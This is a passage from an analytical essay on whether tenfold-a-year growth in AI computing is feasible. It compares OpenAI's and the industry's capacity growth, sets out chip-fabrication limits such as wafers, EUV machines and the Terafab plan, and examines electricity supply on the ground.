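| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917 |
| Growth over two years | 9.5-fold | 17-fold | 1.8-fold |

The last column accounts for the whole gap. OpenAI got 1.8 times as much computing from each megawatt at the end of 2025 as two years earlier, an improvement of about 33% a year. It had 515 H100-equivalents per megawatt in 2023, which is between the A100 and H100 values in the conversion table, and 917 in 2025, which is between the H100 and GB200 values. One would expect this if the company kept its old chips running while adding new ones.

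The 33% also agrees with a longer record. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating, from 2019 to early 2025. Among these systems, performance grew 2.5-fold a year, power needs doubled every year, and performance per watt rose by 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips. The paper measures performance in 16-bit arithmetic, so the match with OpenAI's 8-bit figures is only approximate.

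But Epoch AI has figures only for OpenAI's gigawatts, and it derives the H100-equivalents from them. To do this, it assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. The efficiency gain is therefore partly a result of this assumption.

As a check, Epoch AI also estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from its reported spending on cloud computing ($6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025) and the going rental prices. This second method gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, very close to the first method's result, but 506,000 at the end of 2024, compared with 384,000 from the first. By the second method, capacity grew only 3.2-fold in 2025, about the same as OpenAI's gigawatts. The error ranges of the two methods overlap, and Epoch AI prefers the first because it needs fewer assumptions.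 I think fourfold growth is likelier but not established, and I am more confident in the threefold growth in gigawatts.

Even the gigawatt figures are imprecise. OpenAI seems to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the 0.2 GW figure could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. Growth over the two years could then be anywhere from 2.7-fold to 3.6-fold a year. OpenAI also didn't specify whether it meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI is 90% confident that it meant IT power, partly because facility power would imply that OpenAI has surprisingly few chips, just over a million H100-equivalents. The growth rate is the same either way, provided OpenAI used one definition throughout.

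OpenAI's growth appears to have continued in 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year, roughly triple its 2025 spending. Epoch AI infers that its computing capacity will more than triple. If capacity triples and efficiency improves by another 34%, OpenAI would need about 2.2 times the power, or 4.3 GW by the end of 2026. This growth rate is higher than the 1.8-fold yearly growth needed to reach its reported goal of 250 GW by 2033, but doubling from 2 GW is much easier than doubling from 100 GW.

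### Tenfold times

If a quantity multiplies by g each year, it takes 1 / log₁₀(g) years to grow tenfold. Growing tenfold takes 3.32 doublings, so the tenfold time is 3.32 times the doubling time.

Epoch AI finds worldwide growth of 3.3-fold a year in H100-equivalents since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, tenfold growth takes 1.9 years, with a range of 1.6 to 2.3. Epoch AI presents this as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales. The rate therefore describes growth in newly added capacity, as Musk's targets do, and the two are directly comparable once they are in the same units.

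The largest single data centre has grown at almost the same rate. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace the record grows tenfold in 1.9 years, compared with 2.8 years for the record in IT power.

| Series | Period | Unit | Growth per year | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chip sales | 2022–2025 | H100-equivalents | 3.3-fold | 1.9 years |
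| Nvidia and Google chip sales | 2023–2025 | GW | 2.4-fold | 2.6 years |
| Nvidia and Google chip sales | 2024–2025 | GW | 1.9-fold | 3.5 years |
| Largest single site | Since August 2024 | H100-equivalents | 3.3-fold | 1.9 years |
| Largest single site | Since mid-2024 | GW | 2.3-fold | 2.8 years |
| OpenAI | 2023–2025 | H100-equivalents | 4.1-fold | 1.6 years |
| OpenAI | 2023–2025 | GW | 3.1-fold | 2.0 years |
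| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 16-bit performance | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | GW | 2.0-fold | 3.3 years |

None of these series has come close to growing tenfold in a year. OpenAI's computing capacity came nearest, growing 4.5-fold in 2025 by Epoch AI's preferred method.

SpaceX's own growth on the ground is among the fastest. Its first 100,000 Hopper chips began operating in September 2024 and needed about 0.145 GW of IT power. By the end of June 2026, 22 months later, the company reported 1.4 GW, nearly ten times as much, which is 3.4-fold growth a year. To meet its 2027 ground target, SpaceX would have to grow faster, by four- to fivefold, from a base of 2 GW, more than ten times its original capacity.

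A single company can also outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI had plenty of room to do this, with about 11% of the operating total at the end of 2025. But no company could add 100 GW a year this way, because the whole industry was selling about 17 GW of IT power a year. Beyond a certain size, a company's growth depends on how fast the industry's output grows, so the world rows in the table are the relevant ones.

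### Which unit suits which forecast

Gigawatts are a useful measure mainly because outsiders can check them. A large data centre needs permits, a grid connection or its own generators, and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. When Epoch AI knows the type and number of chips at a site, it multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise it infers the IT power from the cooling equipment, which is less reliable. It reports that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it lists at 1,000 MW probably has between about 700 and 1,400 MW.

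This kind of checking has expanded quickly. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described a database of 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the global total. Outsiders cannot check chip counts in this way. The counts depend on confidential prices, and if the assumed average price is 10% too high, the count is about 9% too low.

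Electricity consumption is an imperfect check on capacity growth, because even past consumption has to be estimated. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* compares two sets of historical estimates for data centres, from the International Energy Agency and S&P Global. Consumption also depends on how hard operators run their machines.

But gigawatts have a serious fault as a measure of AI capacity, because they don't account for how much computing the chips do per watt. In November 2026 the AI data centre with the most IT power was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 had the most computing capacity, with 946 MW of IT power. Its Nvidia Blackwell chips provide about 50% more computing per megawatt than the Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle.

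The ranking of sites can also depend on whether it uses facility power or IT power. Epoch AI's first database listed facility power, while its November ranking uses IT power, which puts New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2. At Epoch AI's default ratios of facility power to IT power, 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for SpaceX, New Carlisle's facility power would be about 1,240 MW and Colossus 2's about 1,320 MW, so Colossus 2 would rank higher.

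Comparisons between companies depend just as much on the measure used. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, or 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's estimates put it at 68% in H100-equivalents, while Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. The memo came from a competitor, but part of the gap between capacity and spending is real, because Trainium chips are cheaper and made up perhaps half of Anthropic's capacity.

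Both units can count capacity that isn't working yet, since a gigawatt figure can include a building with power and cooling but no chips, and a chip count can include chips that have no building to run in. Epoch AI estimates that about 69% of the AI computing capacity Google owned at the end of 2025 was operating. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months after the servers had arrived.

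This delay matters more the faster the industry grows. If all chips take one quarter to install and the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, about 74% of the chips sold are running. At tenfold growth, only 56% are. A company on Musk's schedule could therefore accurately report buying almost twice as many chips as it has running.

Gigawatts are the right unit for forecasting electricity demand and construction, and the only fair one for testing targets that companies announce in gigawatts. Comparing Musk's schedule with the 3.3-fold growth in H100-equivalents makes the schedule look closer to past growth than it is, because capacity in gigawatts grew only about 2.4-fold. If efficiency kept improving at its recent pace, a tenfold rise in gigawatts would mean a more than thirteenfold rise in computing capacity.

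H100-equivalents are better for forecasting what AI developers can do with their machines, such as how large a model they can train. They are a poor guide to the work that chip factories have to do, because computing capacity can grow without more chips. In the supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. A forecast of factory work has to start from the number of physical chips and how many each wafer yields.

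## Chip fabrication: how many gigawatts of chips can be made

One gigawatt of AI computing takes about 354,000 wafers, more than 60% of them for memory, according to a June 2026 estimate by Nishball and colleagues. Musk has said that launches could "maybe" reach 100 GW a year by the end of 2029. That would take about 35 million wafers a year, twice the entire output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors.

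### What goes into an AI chip

Factories build processors on a wafer layer by layer. For each layer, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shine light on it through a stencil called a mask. Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in March 2026 that a wafer made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process has about 70 such layers, and that about 20 of them need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Factories then cut the finished wafer into pieces called dies, and the share of dies that work is the yield.

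SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the production of HBM, which they make by stacking dies of DRAM, the working memory of computers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio is heading toward four.

The last step, packaging, joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, mounts both on a shared layer of silicon that carries data between them. Epoch AI assumes that factories make the processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package them about 8 weeks before.

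### Wafers for each target

Dylan Patel gave a second conversion in March, for Nvidia's Rubin chips. By his count, a gigawatt of these chips takes 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of DRAM, or 231,000 in total. Those wafers need about 2 million EUV exposures. An EUV machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 591,000 exposures a year, so making a gigawatt of chips a year takes about 3.4 machines, which he rounds to 3.5.

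| AI computing made per year | Wafers per year (at 354,000 per GW) | Wafer starts per month | Compared with TSMC's total output | EUV machines (at 3.5 per GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 354,000 | 29,500 | 2% | 3.5 |
| 10 GW | 3.5 million | 295,000 | 21% | 35 |
| 100 GW | 35 million | 2.95 million | 2.1 times | 350 |
| 1,000 GW | 354 million | 29.5 million | 21 times | 3,500 |

The comparison with TSMC gives only a sense of scale, because TSMC doesn't make DRAM. A fairer test uses the 3-nanometre wafers alone. Epoch AI estimates from TSMC's revenue that the company shipped about 400,000 of them in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 1.6 million a year. Each gigawatt needs 55,000, so making 1 GW of chips a year would take 3% of that output, 10 GW would take 34%, and 100 GW would take 3.4 times the output.

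The two conversions differ by a factor of about 1.5, possibly because they measure different things. Dylan Patel spoke of "data center capacity", which suggests facility power, while Nishball and colleagues refer to "deployed compute", which is closer to IT power. If facility power is 1.4 times IT power, Patel's figure becomes about 323,000 wafers per gigawatt of IT power. He also left out packaging wafers, which Nishball and colleagues include. Epoch AI's packaging estimates for 2025 imply about 38,000 of those per gigawatt of IT power, which would bring the total to 361,000. That is close to SemiAnalysis's 354,000, but this could be chance, since SemiAnalysis doesn't itemise its figure.

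The logic part of these estimates may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers for their 2025 production, or around 400,000 wafers. The AI chips sold that year need about 20 GW of facility power, which works out to 20,000 wafers per gigawatt, about a third of Dylan Patel's 61,000. Part of the gap exists because Epoch AI counts only the AI processors, while Rubin systems also use advanced wafers for ordinary processors and network switches. Using the lower logic figure would only reduce Patel's total from 231,000 to 190,000 wafers per gigawatt, because most of the wafers are for memory.

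### Why a new factory takes years

A chip company has to build a clean room, an enormous hall with almost no dust in the air, then install the machines and prove that the whole line makes working chips reliably. These steps mostly have to happen in order, so extra money doesn't shorten the process much. Dylan Patel estimates that construction takes two to three years, compared with less than a year for a data centre.

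EUV machines also take many months to deliver and install. ASML assembles and tests each one in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in many planeloads, then rebuilds and tests it again.

TSMC itself allows more than three years for its newest American project. In November 2026 it filed plans for a $22.6 billion factory in Brazos County, Texas. The plans include $14 billion for tools and equipment, mostly budgeted for 2030, and production is due to start in 2031 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*).

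These lead times already limit how many chips can ship by the end of 2029. Chips that ship in December 2029 need processor dies made by about August 2029. If a factory takes two to three years to build, construction has to start between August 2026 and August 2027, and even those dates leave no time to improve the yield. So most of the factories that could supply a 100 GW launch rate in December 2029 should be under construction now or within months.

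TSMC was late to expand. Chiam and colleagues point out that the AI construction boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. In March 2026 they expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years.

### Moving wafers from phones to AI

The output of AI chips, measured in gigawatts, can grow in three ways, and their effects multiply:

growth in AI gigawatts = growth in AI's share of wafers × growth in total wafers × growth in watts per wafer

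The quickest way to make more AI chips is to shift existing wafer production to AI, because the factories already exist, but this option is nearly used up. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting the ordinary processors and network chips in AI systems. That increase would multiply AI's supply of these wafers by about 1.4. Going from 86% to 100% would multiply it by only 1.16 and leave none for phone and laptop makers.

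Phones are the largest remaining source of wafers for AI. Smartphone chips were due to take 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of these to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin chips. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, a quarter of the wafers would add about 2 GW, and all of them would add about 8 GW.

Musk's AI companies alone could use more than that. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite shipments* reports that on an earnings call in October 2026 they set a target of 13 GW of computing by the end of 2027. If they start 2027 with 2 GW and add the other 11 GW with Rubin chips, they will need about 605,000 3-nanometre wafers.

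The older 5-nanometre process has more spare capacity, which explains why Epoch AI's figure of 12% for 2025 is so much lower. Designers could keep making chips on those lines as their newest products move to 3 nanometres. They could also return to 7-nanometre lines, and those chips would count equally toward a target set in gigawatts. Dylan Patel thinks this could happen if demand is extreme enough, but expects the chips to perform far worse than their raw speed suggests. Large models run on hundreds of chips at once, and splitting the work among more, weaker chips adds delays as data moves between them.

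Older logic lines wouldn't help with memory anyway. Nishball and colleagues project that AI-related demand will take roughly 70% of the world's DRAM wafers by 2027, up from 12% in 2023, so reallocating the remaining wafers could then increase AI's share by at most a factor of 1.4.

Chiam and colleagues also estimate that if phone and computer shipments fell by 25%, the freed DRAM would equal nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand, measured in bits. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would yield only 20–27% more HBM. They expect a smaller fall, of 10–15%, and think memory makers have already planned for it.

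Memory makers also have less reason than before to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Shortages have raised the price of ordinary DRAM so much that its profit margins are close to or above those on HBM. AI companies would probably have to pay more than their current contract prices to get more HBM.

### Building more capacity

New capacity has grown quickly by the standards of heavy industry, but nowhere near tenfold a year. Epoch AI's figures give the growth in TSMC's advanced wafers, its CoWoS packaging capacity and the HBM market:

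| Series | Period | Start | End | Growth per year | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 3-nanometre wafers | 2024–2025 | 0.71 million | 1.28 million | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| TSMC 3- and 5-nanometre wafers | 2024–2025 | 2.2 million | 3.4 million | 1.5-fold | 5.4 years |
| CoWoS wafers per month | End of 2023 to end of 2026 | 14,500 | 100,000 (expected) | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years |
| HBM sales | 2024–2025 | $18 billion | $35 billion | 1.9-fold | 3.5 years |

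Even these rates somewhat overstate how fast the industry can expand production. The 3-nanometre process was still new in 2024, so its output grew from a small base. HBM growth is measured in dollar sales, so it includes price changes and shifts to more expensive memory. CoWoS growth is slowing, from 2.6-fold in 2024 to 1.9-fold in 2025 and an expected 1.4-fold in 2026.

Packaging is the easiest of these to expand. In 2025 AI chips used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity, and Epoch AI concluded that packaging and HBM were the main limits on production that year. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought the packaging shortage was easing. Other firms, such as ASE and Amkor, can package the chips, and Intel has its own method. TSMC also had little reason to add packaging lines without processors to put through them.

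Total chip capacity grows much more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, written before the AI boom, reports an ASML forecast that the world's wafer capacity would grow by 6.5% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take 37 years. The forecast now looks low because of AI demand, but suppliers were planning for growth at roughly that rate.

### The limit set by ASML

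Dylan Patel expects EUV machines to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029. In March he put ASML's output at about 70 machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. Added to the 250 to 300 machines already in use, that would bring the world's total to about 700 by the end of 2030:

700 machines / 3.5 machines per GW = 200 GW a year

That is the ceiling if every EUV machine in the world makes AI chips. Making enough chips for OpenAI's target of a gigawatt a week would require about a quarter of those machines.

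ASML has since raised its plans. It intended to increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). In October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that even this "will not fully meet the demand of our customers" in either year, and that ASML was looking for ways to expand further (quoted in Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026).

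If the 30% applies to EUV machines and ASML repeats it every year, the world would have about 700 machines at the end of 2029, a year earlier than Dylan Patel forecasts. One company launching 100 GW a year at that point would need about half of them. Launching a terawatt a year would take the 3,500 machines shown in the table, a total the world would not reach until 2036 at this rate.

Better machines would bring these dates forward. ASML has more than doubled the amount of work each machine can do over roughly a decade, and Dylan Patel's estimate leaves out future gains. If machines in the 2030s did twice as much work, the terawatt date would move to 2033, but that would still leave no capacity to make chips for phones, cars or ordinary computers.

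ASML could find it hard to grow by 30% every year, because its EUV machines are complex and many of its suppliers would have to expand too. Each machine has about 18 mirrors and lenses, for which the German company Carl Zeiss is the most important supplier, and a light source that fires a laser at falling droplets of tin. More than 10,000 suppliers contribute parts. ASML once planned to have capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, but Dylan Patel put its 2026 output at about 70. A competitor is unlikely to fill the gap this decade, since Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many.

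### Getting more watts from each wafer

A chip that draws more power helps meet a gigawatt target without more wafers. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's A100 at 400 watts and the H100 at 700 watts. Each has a single large processor die, so power per die rose by 75% from the A100 to the H100.

Power per die has increased little since the H100. The B200 draws about 1,200 watts and the B300 draws 1,400, but both use two dies, each about as large as an H100's, so each die draws 600 to 700 watts.

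Recent chip designs have made memory a tighter limit on how many gigawatts of chips can be made. The B300 has 50% more HBM than the B200 but draws only about 17% more power, so a gigawatt of B300s needs nearly 30% more memory than a gigawatt of B200s. Rubin has as much HBM as the B300, but uses a newer type that takes more wafer area per bit.

Designers could run their chips faster, which would use more power without requiring more silicon. But power rises faster than speed, so each extra gigawatt would add less computing than the existing ones provide. For a rough forecast, watts per wafer can be treated as constant.

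After 2027, AI's share of wafer output can grow by at most a factor of 1.16, so a tenfold rise in one year would need total wafer output to grow about 8.6-fold. The fastest one-year growth in the table for advanced wafers is 1.8-fold.

### Chips are scarcer than power, for now

Nishball and colleagues argue that chips have already become a tighter limit than electricity. They expect data centre capacity outside China to grow from 89 GW in 2026 to as much as 338 GW in 2030, and to exceed what planned deliveries of AI chips will need by tens of gigawatts over the next few years. Musk's main argument for putting data centres in orbit is that electricity on the ground will run short, but orbital data centres need the same chips, so they can't solve a chip shortage.

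SemiAnalysis sells the detailed forecasts behind this view, so outsiders can't check all of it. Fouquet's statement supports the part about chip supply but isn't evidence that power is plentiful. The 338 GW figure is also optimistic because it includes capacity that nobody has announced. Nishball and colleagues expect significant relief from the chip shortage only between 2032 and 2034, when TSMC's factories in Arizona and Japan are fully running and memory makers have added capacity.

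### Can Terafab close the gap?

Terafab, SpaceX and Tesla's chip factory, is Musk's answer to this shortage. His March plan starts at 100,000 wafer starts a month and rises to 1 million. That would be about 68% of TSMC's current capacity, which took TSMC three decades to build. At full size:

12 million wafers a year / 354,000 wafers per GW ≈ 34 GW a year

Dylan Patel's lower conversion gives 52 GW. Either result would exceed the whole industry's output in 2025, but the goal of a terawatt a year is about 20 to 30 times as much. The initial 100,000 wafer starts a month would supply 3.4 to 5.2 GW a year. Musk also plans to keep about a fifth of Terafab's output for use on the ground, including in robots and cars.

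Nishball and colleagues suspect that the "tera" is mostly branding, like the "giga" in Tesla's Gigafactory. They also conclude that the terawatt would only barely work as a total built up over 15 to 20 years. Even 20 years of production at 34 GW a year would come to only 680 GW.

#### What exists so far

On 6 August SpaceX and Tesla presented the first phase of Terafab, a $16.8 billion investment in Grimes County, Texas. The finished campus would have more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, with logic, memory, packaging and testing on one site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. Total investment could reach $119 billion, according to Jin's *Началось строительство гигантского Terafab* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT. Jin's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (2026) reports that by late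 September builders had poured concrete foundations and were still clearing land.

On the October earnings call, Musk said the target for volume production was the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called the date "highly aspirational", with "big error bars". Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) quotes him calling the schedule "very aggressive".

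That leaves a little over two years from the start of construction, at the fast end of Dylan Patel's range. TSMC, which has far more experience, plans to take until 2031 in the next county. Volume production also only means the factory has started selling chips in quantity. In Musk's schedule, SpaceX is already launching 10 GW a year at the end of 2028, two to three times what 100,000 wafer starts a month would supply.

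The budget also looks small for the full plan. If Terafab makes the mix of wafers assumed in Dylan Patel's conversion, 1 million wafer starts a month would need about 180 EUV machines, more than two and a half years of ASML's output at the 2026 rate. At $300 to $400 million each, the machines alone would cost $54 to $73 billion. That is about half of the reported budget of $119 billion or more, which would also have to cover buildings and all other equipment.

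#### A licensed process

In June, Nishball and colleagues saw manufacturing knowledge as Terafab's biggest problem. Tesla has no chip-making process of its own, so they thought Terafab would have to license one. According to *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026), a report from the small Hungarian technology site HardverFokusz.hu, Intel's chief executive has since confirmed that Terafab will license Intel's 14A process and that Musk's team will build and run the factory. TSMC has declined to license its own process, but it may help with construction and maintenance in return for some of the capacity.

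The licence lets Terafab skip years of research, but it would still have to reach a good yield in a new factory with a new workforce. *Tesla taps Intel 18A veteran to lead Terafab chip project in Texas* (Li, 2026) reports that Tesla has hired a director, Gary Jiang, who spent nearly 18 years in manufacturing at Intel. The future of the 14A process itself is less settled. In *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, James (2026) wrote in June that two deadlines later in the year would decide it.

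14A is a logic process, but most of the wafers needed for a gigawatt of chips are for memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron hold thousands of patents on memory production, and Nishball and colleagues think a supply contract or joint investment with one of them is more realistic than making memory from scratch.

#### Custom chips

Terafab could make custom chips that use ordinary DRAM instead of the HBM in Nvidia's AI chips. Ordinary DRAM takes about a third as much wafer area per bit. If all 170,000 memory wafers in Dylan Patel's conversion were for HBM (some aren't), the switch would cut the total from 231,000 wafers per gigawatt to about 118,000, and Terafab's full output would be about 100 GW a year. But ordinary DRAM delivers data much more slowly, so these chips would suit some AI work better than others.

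The most generous case is a Terafab that makes only processors. At 2025's rate of about 20,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, 12 million wafers would be enough for 600 GW a year, or 60% of a terawatt. But other companies would have to supply the memory. At Dylan Patel's rate for HBM, they would need about 100 million wafers a year, several times TSMC's output.

#### Faster tool deliveries

Musk also said in October that ASML and other suppliers had agreed to speed up deliveries to Terafab. HardverFokusz.hu lists orders with ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. Early deliveries could save Terafab months on a two-year schedule.

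ASML can't fill all its orders for 2027 and 2028, so delivering a machine to Terafab early will probably delay a delivery to another chip maker. Early deliveries would increase SpaceX's share of the world's chips, but the number of gigawatts of chips the industry can make would stay about the same until ASML builds more machines.

Even in SemiAnalysis's "Elon Musk case", which models a future where Terafab succeeds, Terafab reaches a million wafer starts a month only by 2040.

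## Electricity supply on the ground

The AI chips sold in 2025 need about 20 GW of facility power. By 2030, power companies and data-centre developers could perhaps supply three times that much each year, at a higher price. Adding 100 GW of AI data centres a year would take about 60% of the expected yearly growth in the world's electricity use, and adding a terawatt a year would take six times that growth.

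### What power systems add in a year

American developers added 53 GW of generating capacity to the grid in 2025, the most since 2002, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). For 2026 they planned 86 GW, mainly 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas.

Developers usually build less than they plan. EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025) shows that as late as August 2025 they expected to add 64 GW that year, but they delivered about 83% of that. If they deliver the same share of their 2026 plans, they will add 71 GW. Batteries seem to be coming closer to plan. A later EIA count (2026) shows that operators added 8.3 GW of batteries in the first half of 2026 and planned another 14 GW in the second.

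China added about 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025, ten times what the United States added. Its total capacity grew by 16.1% to 3,890 GW, with 315 GW of new solar and 119 GW of new wind, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Thermal plants, which mostly burn coal, grew by 6% to just over 1,500 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026), so they account for about 85 GW of the increase.

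### How much of that is dependable

All these figures are nameplate capacity. A solar panel produces nothing at night, and a battery only stores what other equipment has generated. A data centre that runs around the clock needs enough energy over the year and enough power in every hour, including when supply is tightest.

Energy is the easier test. If new American solar panels average 25% of their rating and wind turbines 35%, which are typical values, and the gas plants run constantly, then the 86 GW planned for 2026 would supply:

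43.4 × 0.25 + 11.8 × 0.35 + 6.3 ≈ 21 GW on average

Meeting demand at every hour is harder. Of the plants planned for 2026, only the 6.3 GW of gas can run at any hour. If the 24 GW of planned batteries can discharge at full power for four hours, they hold 96 gigawatt-hours, enough to supply 6 GW of data centres through 16 hours of darkness but not through a cloudy week.

For China, Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) gives a useful check. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of the country's capacity at the end of the year but generated only 22% of its electricity. Each gigawatt of wind or solar therefore produced about 31% as much as a gigawatt of everything else:

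(22 / 47.3) / (78 / 52.7) ≈ 0.31

This slightly understates wind and solar output, since many of the new plants ran for only part of the year. If China's other plants averaged half their rated capacity, wind and solar averaged about 16% of theirs, and the 434 GW of wind and solar added in 2025 would supply about 70 GW. The new thermal plants could supply up to 85 GW more, for a total of about 155 GW.

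Globally, growth in electricity use is a better guide than nameplate capacity. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of global demand, which implies a world total of about 27,700 TWh. In *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that demand grew 3% in 2025 and forecasts growth of 3.6% a year from 2026 to 2030. At that rate, demand would rise by about 1,030 TWh in 2026, or 117 GW on average. That figure shows how much growth the industry is preparing for, but utilities could supply more if customers wanted it.

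| AI facility power added per year | Average draw (at 70% use) | Compared with US plans for 2026 (21 GW) | Compared with China's 2025 additions (155 GW) | Compared with growth in world use (117 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 7 GW | 33% | 5% | 6% |
| 100 GW | 70 GW | 3.3 times | 45% | 60% |
| 1,000 GW | 700 GW | 33 times | 4.5 times | 6 times |

A target stated in IT power would need 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as the table shows.

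These comparisons are generous, because they leave no new power for factories, homes and electric cars. American AI companies can also make only limited use of the capacity China adds, and US export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Even so, adding 10 GW a year is clearly feasible, since the industry has already exceeded that rate. Adding a terawatt a year isn't feasible with anything like today's power industry. After five years at that rate, AI would draw 3,500 GW on average, which is more electricity than the whole world now uses.

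The case of 100 GW a year is the difficult one, and it depends on where the electricity would come from.

### Spare capacity on the grid

Connecting to the existing grid is usually the first choice. Nishball and colleagues put the infrastructure cost of a grid-connected data centre at $12–15 million per megawatt. They measure spare capacity on American grids as "headroom", which is dependable supply minus both peak demand and the reserve that grid operators must hold. Their figure for dependable supply counts each wind or solar plant only for the power it reliably contributes when the grid has the least to spare.

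On this measure, headroom in the areas run by US regional grid operators fell from 70.2 GW in 2021 to 18.3 GW in 2025. Nishball and colleagues forecast headroom of 15.9 GW for 2026, then a deficit from 2027 that reaches about 40 GW by 2030. The fall after 2026 is probably less steep than it looks, because the figures up to 2026 appear to include only regions with spare capacity, while the later ones also subtract the shortfalls in other regions.

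With a deficit of 40 GW, the grid would lack its required safety margin on the days of highest demand and might have to cut customers off. On most other days it would have plenty of power, so the deficit doesn't mean that 40 GW of data centres would have no electricity.

More data centres could still be connected cheaply if they used less power when demand on the grid is highest. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid could free 76 GW of capacity if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% at peak times, which is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a Duke University report found room for roughly 100 GW of new data centres without new power plants or grid upgrades.

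These estimates show what the power plants could supply, but it is less clear that data centres would agree to cut their power use. Ostrovsky points out that they would already be doing this if it were easy. An idle AI chip still costs its owner money, and customers expect service at all hours. The technique has worked on a small scale, though. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) cites a demonstration in which a large cloud facility cut its power use by 25% for three hours and still met its service guarantees.

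Data centres also face long waits for a grid connection. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre cluster, the wait is now five to seven years. New transmission lines take four to eight years, according to Qu and colleagues. The magazine Works in Progress argues that delivering electricity to where customers need it matters far more than choosing between gas, nuclear and solar.

One way around this is to build elsewhere. Qu and colleagues simulated data-centre construction in 149 countries and found that 10–15% of the world's data centres would still be waiting for a connection in 2030 if each region relied on expanding its own grid. Moving computing to places with abundant energy, such as Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula, would bring more than 95% of the delayed capacity online. But the simulation uses the IEA's scenarios, in which data-centre growth is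 far below 100 GW a year.

### Bitcoin mines and on-site generation

Bitcoin miners already have the grid connections and substations that AI companies are waiting for, and some also have usable cooling equipment. Converting a mine costs about $10–15 million per megawatt, which can be less than the cost of a new grid-connected site. However, the supply is small. Nishball and colleagues count about 2 GW of contracted conversions by the end of 2026, 5 GW by the end of 2027 and 8 GW by 2028. Other sites that developers have already connected to the grid bring the near-term total to 8–10 GW.

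The next option is behind-the-meter power, generated at the data centre itself. Most of it comes from natural gas, which operators burn in turbines or piston engines or convert to electricity without combustion in fuel cells. On-site generation can be very quick to set up. According to Ostrovsky, xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days.

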